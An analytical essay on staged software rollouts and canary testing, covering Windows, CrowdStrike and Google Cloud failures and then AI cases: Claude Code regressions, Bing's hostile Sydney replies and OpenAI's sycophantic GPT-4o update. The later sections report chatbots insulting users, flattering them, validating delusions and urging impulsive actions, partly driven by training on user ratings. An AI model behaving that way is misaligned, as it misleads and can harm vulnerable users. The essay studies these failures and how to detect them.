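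Random assignment within a ring of volunteers gives a fair estimate of how a change affects those volunteers, but other users may react differently. In 2017, Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android that made documents easier to edit on a phone. Most of the volunteers who commented really liked it. In the experiment, engagement rose among people who edited or created documents, but they were only about 30% of users. It fell among the rest, who only read documents. Users were also 13% more likely to switch away from the default view within five seconds of opening a document. Microsoft redesigned the feature.

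Here the measurements corrected a misleading impression from comments, but even a perfect experiment can give the wrong result if the ring doesn't represent the general public. Suppose a change raises engagement by 5% among editors and lowers it by 5% among readers. If 70% of volunteers are editors and the rest are readers, the experiment will find an average gain of 2%, but the full release will produce a loss of 2% if only 30% of the general public are editors. Adding more volunteers in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

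Using volunteers as the canary and everyone else as the control group would be even worse. If volunteers tend to own newer phones, the new version could crash less often than the old one just because of the phones. Volunteers do write more precise and useful reports, which makes them good at finding faults, but their results are a poor basis for estimating how a release will affect everyone.

Xia and colleagues reviewed hundreds of controlled rollouts of Microsoft Office. Of the rollouts in the two employee rings, 35% had a statistically significant change in at least one measure the company wants to protect, such as the crash rate. In 79% of those cases, the change was detectable within three days. The 35% is not a count of faults, because each measure had a 1% false-alarm rate. A rollout with 20 independent measures would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

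### What the method depends on

A canary works best when the developer has a fair control group, a failure it can measure, quick results and an easy way to reverse the change. A surge in website crashes usually meets all four conditions. Data loss may meet none of the last three, because a user may not open a missing file for months, and restoring the old version of the software does not restore the file. Google's arithmetic about limiting errors also covers only service availability, not incidents such as data leaks.

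Comparison with the control group can also fail if both versions share a database. If the new version overloads it, both groups slow down and the difference between them shrinks, so Google advises developers to check absolute performance too. Even a well-run staged rollout can miss faults when one of these conditions is absent, as has happened with some widely used software.

### Canaries for AI models

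A language model can give worse answers without crashing, slowing down or returning an error. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes. One, released on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

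The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Google advises against running several canaries at once, partly because they can contaminate each other's results. Another of the three changes, an instruction to keep answers short, had shown no problem in several weeks of internal testing. Broader tests run after the complaints found a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation. Anthropic says users' reports led it to the problems, and it now promises to roll out changes more gradually when they could make its models less capable.

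A similar episode had occurred in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline in Claude's performance at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Newer canary designs therefore score the answers themselves. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24–48 hours. The developer monitors errors, delays, user satisfaction and how often answers meet set requirements, and rolls back the change if either of the last two falls. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes a 10% canary with continuous quality scoring and automatic rollback, because a change can do well on a curated test set and still fail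 on unusual real documents.

Grading answers lets a developer detect a change with a much smaller sample than relying on user complaints. If the share of bad answers rose from 30% to 33%, then by the Microsoft formula the developer would need about 3,800 answers from each version with a perfect grader, or about 6,300 with a grader that is wrong 10% of the time. If the developer relied on complaints and users reported one bad answer in 100, it would need about 560,000 from each version. User ratings can also mislead. In 2025, A/B tests favoured a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

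Sequential tests can work on such scores too. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give two versions of a model the same prompts and score each answer, for example for toxicity. The test works like a series of bets that the versions differ, starting with one unit of money. If the versions behave alike, the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every bet and declare a change when the total reaches 20. The developer can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count.

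Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models after fine-tuning them to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected nearly 80% of even the smallest changes to one model, Llama 3, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The test covers only the behaviour the developer chose to score, so a toxicity test would not have found Anthropic's memory bug.

A cruder measure is the share of requests for which two versions choose different kinds of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. *RADE* (2026) recommends this measure for detecting unannounced policy changes, but notes that it misses cases where a correct answer becomes incorrect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) instead checks specific requirements. In a small manual trial, some newer Claude models failed structured-data tasks. One model wrote code that passed every test one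 day, but the code it wrote the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that the service had changed without notice, though ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain the different results.

Changes in what users ask make a control group especially important. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may account for some of this, but a simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. Even with a control group, a canary result from one week may not hold the next if requests keep changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have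 given this problem little formal treatment.

Developers can test a new version without exposing users to it by sending it a copy of real traffic and discarding its responses, which Google calls "teeing". Williams and colleagues do something similar with stored conversations, generating the new model's next reply to each. Both methods give the new model realistic requests, but users don't see its replies, so neither can show how users would react.

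Companies that build on somebody else's model usually can't control when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and some services report the highest ones. The test repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and checks whether the average log probabilities have shifted. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 or more for the two alternatives tested. The researchers used it to monitor 189 model services for over four months. The test can detect a single step of further training, but not whether the answers got better or worse, so a customer who sees a shift still has to rerun its own quality tests.

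## Three software failures and what staged rollout missed

Between 2018 and 2025, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google each released a damaging fault despite using staged releases. Volunteer testers had reported Microsoft's fault, but the company did not recognise what they were describing. CrowdStrike staged its software but not the data files that defined what the software looked for, and one of those files crashed millions of computers. Google released faulty code one region at a time and saw nothing wrong, because the condition that made the code fail did not arise until later.

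### A Windows fault that testers had reported

On 2 October 2018, Microsoft released a major Windows 10 update that deleted some users' files. At first, only people who clicked "check for updates" could get it, and Microsoft paused the release after two days. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) puts reports of actual data loss at 0.01% of installations. More than 700 million devices were running Windows 10 at the time. At the same rate, a full release would have deleted files on about 70,000 of them, although people who seek out updates may be more likely than others to have the unusual settings that exposed the fault.

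The fault came from a fix for a smaller problem. Windows lets users redirect standard folders such as Documents to another place, like a second drive. After the previous major update, some users who had done this complained about empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft wrote code to remove them. Combined with another change to the update process, this code deleted the original folders even if they still contained files. Anyone who had redirected a folder without moving the old files could lose them. An early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, had also redirected some users' folders without moving the existing files.

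Testers had reported deleted files in Feedback Hub as early as three months before the release, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem* (2018). The app lets people vote for each other's reports. Most of the reports about deleted files had only three to ten votes and were among thousands of other comments, including requests for a more modern design.

The pool of testers was large enough to expose this fault. If it affects one installation in 10,000, then 30,000 installations give a 95% chance of at least one loss. But votes are a poor way to find a rare failure. Suppose 100,000 testers install the update and ten lose files. Even if all ten vote for the same report, it gets ten votes, while a design request backed by 1% of testers gets 1,000. Doubling the number of testers would double both totals, so the file loss would rank no higher.

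On 9 October, Microsoft changed Feedback Hub so that testers could rate a problem's severity. The scale runs from one to ten, according to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* (2018). In the example, multiplying votes by severity would still rank the file loss, with a score of 100, below a design request of the lowest severity, with a score of 1,000. The rating helps if engineers read every report of a severe problem, however few votes it has. Microsoft's aim of monitoring serious issues "even when feedback volume is low" suggests that it intended something like this.

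But misdiagnosis may have been a bigger problem than low votes. According to people familiar with the matter cited by Windows Central, engineers saw the reports but mistook them for an older, harmless bug. For two years, Microsoft had received a few complaints each month that an update had deleted someone's files. When it investigated, it found that Windows had signed some users into a temporary account with empty folders, while their files were safe in their usual account. Testers who really lost files described the same symptom, so engineers assumed the same cause.

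This explanation relies on unnamed sources, but it is more specific than Thurrott's guess that Microsoft probably never noticed the reports. If it is right, the severity rating alone would have helped little, because people in the temporary account also believed their files were gone and would have rated the problem just as severe.

Engineers could have told the two bugs apart by following up individual cases. If the ten real losses arrived alongside 20 false alarms from the temporary account, contacting five of the 30 people at random would give an 89% chance of reaching at least one who had really lost files. Test versions of the update could also have logged each time they deleted a non-empty folder, which would have exposed the fault without relying on complaints.

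Microsoft's general measures of quality could miss rare faults. *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) cites a decline in support calls and a record customer rating for the previous update. A fault in one installation out of 10,000 would barely change either figure. Microsoft acknowledges in the same article that it needs to get better at detecting serious problems that produce few reports.

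Starting with a small group limited the damage, but the Release Preview ring gave no advance warning because its testers received the update on the same day as the public (Microsoft, 2018). Another week in that ring would probably have produced a few more reports of the same ambiguous kind. Microsoft could not guarantee that its support staff would recover the deleted files. It gave a corrected version to testers on 9 October and resumed the public release on 13 November, when it said it had no further evidence of data loss.

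### The CrowdStrike update that skipped staging

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Those devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that September, the committee's chairman described grounded flights, cancelled medical procedures and emergency calls that did not go through.

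Falcon receives two kinds of update. One changes the program itself. The other, called Rapid Response Content, contains patterns for the program to look for, and CrowdStrike classifies it as data rather than code. The company released program updates in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent Rapid Response Content to all customers at once.

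The crash required both a flaw in Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, and a later detection pattern that triggered it. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that could detect attacks on named pipes, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of the new feature listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. At first this did no harm, because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon didn't need to read it. One of the patterns CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist and read an invalid part of memory instead. Part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

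CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got through each check and what the company changed.

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values | Automatic comparison |
| Automated tests | The test patterns accepted any value in field 21 | Tests with a specific value in every field |
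| Stress test | The test pattern matched every possible value | Tests of every new pattern |
| Validation of new patterns | The validator assumed that Falcon supplied 21 values | Check against the number actually supplied |
| Falcon on the customer's computer | It did not check the length of the list before reading | Length check |
| Release | Every customer received new patterns together | Canary release, then successively larger groups |

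CrowdStrike used 12 automated test cases, and adding thousands more that also accepted any value in field 21 would not have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) mentions the success of earlier patterns as one reason for trusting the new ones. The company had released four between March and April, and they had worked as expected on customers' computers. But none of the four used field 21, so months of use on a very large number of machines did not expose them to this fault.

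CrowdStrike sent patterns to everyone at once for speed. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a customer still waiting for a new pattern may have no protection against a new attack. The company sent 10 to 12 of these updates every day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. A full program release cannot keep up with that pace, but a short canary stage could have. The fault crashed a computer the next time Windows notified Falcon of activity on a named pipe, so releasing the update to a small group a few minutes early would probably have exposed it.

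CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, during which it hit an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. If the company had first sent it to one in every 1,000 of those machines and then stopped, about 8,500 would have crashed. A crashed computer cannot send an error report, so the company would have needed to treat silence from that first group as a sign of failure.

A fast rollback could not replace a canary release in this case. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but CrowdStrike and its customers had to repair many of the others, at first by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

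The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content in stages and lets customers choose whether to receive it early or late. A hospital can therefore avoid going first, but the staging depends on enough varied customers choosing to receive updates early. A fault that affects only hospital equipment will not appear in an early group with no hospitals.

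Staging this kind of update had a precedent. At the House hearing, Representative Swalwell recalled that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally and developed a way to automatically restore a computer to a working state.

### A trigger that came after Google's rollout

Google Cloud rents computing power and software to other companies. For each request, a program called Service Control checks, among other things, whether the customer has exceeded a usage quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. Two weeks later, the code failed in every region at once. Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains why the staged rollout had not revealed the fault.

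The new code ran only when a quota policy required it, and no such policy arrived during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy change with some fields mistakenly left blank went into Google's database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds because quotas apply globally. In each region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use a missing value, and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy, and crashed again.

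Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares this kind of fault to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. The condition that sets it off can be called a dormant trigger. CrowdStrike's mismatch had one too. Falcon's code went through a staged release in February and ran without trouble until July.

Waiting longer in each region would have been a very inefficient way to find Google's fault. Until a policy with blank fields arrived, no request could trigger the fault, so even a billion requests would not have revealed it. The chance of finding it depended on how many such policies arrived during the rollout. If one arrived once a year on average, a two-week rollout would have about a 4% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three years. Doubling the number of customers would shorten the wait only if it also brought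 more such policies.

If a slower rollout had still been under way on 12 June, the damage would have been smaller, because regions with the old code would have kept working. But the regions with the new code would all have failed at nearly the same time, because the policy reached them within seconds of each other.

Google's report says that a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers switch a feature on gradually, would have caught the problem before the outage. Hochstein reasonably asks how Google can know this when the fault took two weeks to appear. A flag controls where the code runs, but the code fails only when it reads a policy with a blank field. If engineers had switched the feature on everywhere by 12 June without trying such a policy, the outage would have been just as large. The flag would have helped if they had tested faulty policies while switching the feature on, or if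 the feature had still been off in some regions when the blank fields arrived.

Two other remedies deal with the trigger directly. Testing the new code on a policy with blank fields would have revealed the crash before release. Releasing the policy change one region at a time would probably have confined the crash to the first region, if Google had waited long enough to see it. Google has promised to test error handling better and to copy such data gradually.

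Hochstein wonders whether staging data could cause a future outage by leaving regions with inconsistent information. A customer whose quota had just gone up might be able to use the increase in one region and get errors in another. A few minutes' delay seems minor for most quota changes, but it would matter more if Google were cutting off somebody who was attacking the service.

Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that it still serves requests when one of its checks breaks. This would have prevented most of the harm even if nobody had foreseen the blank fields. Failing open suits a quota check, where it would probably allow some excess use for a while, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may see a file.

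Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used a built-in emergency switch to turn off the faulty code everywhere. But in some larger regions, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery in the Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) gives three hours for the main incident, while Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives almost seven and a half because it counts the time until the last product recovered.

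Google did not post a public notice for about an hour because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because they ran it on Google's cloud.

### Which precautions would have worked

More exposure would not have prevented any of these failures. Microsoft already had reports of the file loss, and the other two faults could not occur until their triggers arrived.

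| Precaution | Windows | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testers or traffic | No | No | No |
| Longer stages for new code | Unlikely | No | No |
| Following up individual reports | Yes | No reports to follow | No reports to follow |
| Staging the change that set off the fault | In place, and limited the damage | Yes | Yes |
| Testing the exact condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row makes prevention look easier than it was. To catch these bugs, Microsoft needed a test computer with a redirected folder and some files left in the old one, CrowdStrike needed a pattern with a specific value in field 21, and Google needed a policy with a blank field. Each test is simple once engineers know the cause, but before release they have to choose which of an enormous number of conditions to test. Microsoft counted 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers (the programs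 that operate hardware), and that count doesn't include the ways people arrange their folders. Hochstein also warns that listing the precautions a company failed to take makes its engineers look careless without explaining why their decisions made sense at the time.

Developers can cover some of the unforeseen conditions by fuzzing, or feeding a program many random or malformed inputs. Fuzzing can test a blank field even if no developer has foreseen why it might be blank. CrowdStrike has fuzzed the feature that failed and is extending the method to other features. But fuzzing that only detects crashes would not have caught the Windows fault, because the update deleted the files without crashing.

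Staged rollout can limit the damage from a failure that nobody thought to test for, but only if it covers every change that can alter how the system behaves, including changes to data and settings. Companies have good reasons to exempt urgent changes, but these often reach the most machines fastest.

AI services depend on such settings too. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that all its Gemini models share. The new configuration caused failures on certain requests, which reduced the filter's capacity, and customers using any Gemini model through Google's Vertex AI platform could get errors. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the old configuration. The incident lasted one hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud's incident log.

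Customers' ordinary requests triggered this fault, so a canary release of the new configuration would have had a good chance of exposing it. Staging each new Gemini model carefully would not have helped, because the models had not changed. Google has since promised mandatory checks during rollouts and closer monitoring of the services its models depend on.

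## Chatbots released to everyone: Bing in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

A chatbot's answer can do harm even when it contains no technical error and the user enjoys reading it. Some bad answers are easy to recognise, like the hostile replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Flattery is harder to recognise. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, but those who tried it before the full release liked it. Psychological harm is even harder to detect, because it can take months to develop and usually has several possible causes.

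### Bing's hostile replies

In February 2023, Microsoft gave testers in more than 169 countries a preview of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within days, some of them got bizarre or hostile replies. The chatbot compared one technology reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. It told another, Kevin Roose of The New York Times, that it loved him.

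Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, traced the problem to chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to copy a user's tone. People were also using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision". 71% of users' ratings of Bing's answers were positive.

Microsoft soon limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. In its data, most users found their answer within five questions, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Exposure to this fault therefore depended on the number of long conversations, and millions of short searches would have added almost nothing to that exposure.

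An earlier public trial had probably already revealed the kind of behaviour that Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post of 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum, in which a user in India complained of abusive replies from a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman could not authenticate the replies, but they closely resemble the later ones. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy of the thread.

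The user had reported the failure, but a support agent replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). After the February release, a Microsoft executive claimed that a year of trials had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) suggests that the company was already working on the problem, but in the statement it quotes, Microsoft says only that earlier tests had informed the new product. That does not establish that anyone had acted on the complaints from India.

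### How training made GPT-4o more sycophantic

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their real interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

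OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

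The weights given to the signals matter a great deal. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one get the scores below.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total, weighted 70/30 | Total, weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Raising the weight on user ratings from 30% to 40% switches training from favouring the candid answer to favouring the flattering one, although neither answer has changed.

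The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Testing changes separately cannot reveal an effect of their combination, but OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it.

### From favourable tests to a rollback

The combined model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries,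 2025).

OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The version it eventually released was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before launch, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal review.

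OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because users who had tried it responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The experienced testers who had vague doubts about the model were judging a quality that the other tests did not measure, so good results on those tests were no reason to discount their doubts. Ignoring a vague objection isn't always a mistake, since experienced testers will sometimes dislike a good model.

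The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

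Detecting the problem took only about three days, partly because the release was public. People who believed the praise had no reason to complain, and many of the people who complained were not in distress and could see that the praise was absurd.

The rollback returned users to a version from late March that OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the late-March version was one of them. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If it was also the control in the A/B test, both groups were already getting flattery, so even a test that measured sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was.

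### When users like the fault

Tesla's drivers had little reason to complain about rolling stops because they had chosen them. Flattery can be harder to detect, since users may reward it with higher ratings. Suppose a flattering version raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 72%. With 1,000 ratings of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the change ranges from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of six, so a cautious developer might wait. With 100,000 ratings of each, the interval narrows to a rise of 1.6 to 2.4 points, so the developer can be confident users prefer the new version.

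Suppose the flattering version also encourages one user in 10,000 to act on a delusion, and these users are grateful for its support. If each of the 100,000 ratings comes from a different person, about ten come from users the chatbot has harmed, and those ratings count in favour of the release. A larger test would measure approval more precisely and harm more people, but it would give the developer no better idea of the harm.

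Real ratings show some of this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could give users false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average.

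Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings can therefore reveal harm once a user recognises it. Sharma and colleagues caution that each rating applies to a whole conversation, and that they could not see how the same person would have rated a different answer.

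Experiments avoid part of that problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave objective advice. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also trusted a sycophantic model more, even though such models could worsen their judgment.

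User approval is still useful information, because a chatbot can be both flattering and helpful. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a measurably sycophantic model improved people's accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Some people also have good reasons to want affirmation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* and found that users facing trauma or isolation often sought affirmation for emotional support. They argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided. Even if they are right, developers may still need a measure of harm that does not depend on whether users are pleased.

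### Looking for signs of distress

OpenAI had warnings before the April update. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

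Public posts may have contained a much earlier clue. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers then replayed the posts through a monitoring program as if they were arriving live. Its sequential test would have raised an alert about the growth in therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback.

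That date depends partly on hindsight, because the researchers already knew therapy was a topic worth watching. When the program used topic categories learned from only the first 16 weeks of posts, it raised no alert. The program also detected a new use rather than a harm, and a fifth of the posts about therapy alone told personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact. But evidence of a new use would have been enough reason to start testing how the model handled it.

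*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives OpenAI's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble. The last column below applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
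| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. The numbers also describe a period after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so they do not measure the effect of the April update.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined the signs it was looking for, asked outside experts to review the definitions, and analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the results substantially, and that a system sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag some people wrongly. Suppose a system catches 80% of real cases and flags 0.07% of all users. The true rate is about 0.05% if the system wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, but only about 0.013% if it wrongly flags 0.06%. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates with the estimates.

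Even a perfect count would not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. The count could rise even while the chatbot was helping, if more people in trouble came to it for support. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers need to know how similar people would have done without it or with a different version.

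OpenAI has enough users to make the second comparison. Suppose a new version raised the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week from 0.07% to 0.08%, or another 80,000 people. By the Microsoft formula for A/B tests, OpenAI would need about 1.2 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Each group would be only 0.15% of its weekly users, so a large pool is very valuable once the developer measures the harm itself.

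Time is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. If a user takes six months to become dependent, they will probably have talked to several versions by then. A short A/B test would miss the effect, and a longer one would have to keep the same people on the same version for months.

### Evidence that chatbots cause harm

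Ibrahim and colleagues provide some of the best causal evidence, from a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group with no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs repeating, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed from the start.

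In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This result is hard to interpret because heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

Measuring people twice helps to separate these explanations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that how intensively people used a social chatbot at the first measurement did not directly predict their well-being at the second. It also reports an indirect link, in which sustained companionship predicted less human interaction, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The finding of no direct link covers only people who kept using their chatbots, so it could miss harm to anyone who stopped because they felt worse.

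Some chatbots may help their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a purpose-built well-being app. Students' loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster among those offered the app. This is good evidence for that app but weak evidence about a general chatbot trained partly on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits for psychosocial health or well-being.

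All of these trials are too small to provide much evidence about psychosis. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 1,364 participants would include about one such person. A chatbot that doubled the rate would add one more, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre for chatbot use that had worsened psychosis. It found 28 cases, or 0.013%. Seventeen of these patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new ones in previously healthy people in three.

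Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release. This fits the idea that a sycophantic model made matters worse, but that period spans more than half of the records, ChatGPT was gaining users, and growing awareness of the problem could have led clinicians to ask about chatbots more often. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. They also suggest that their 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the comparison is weak because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week.

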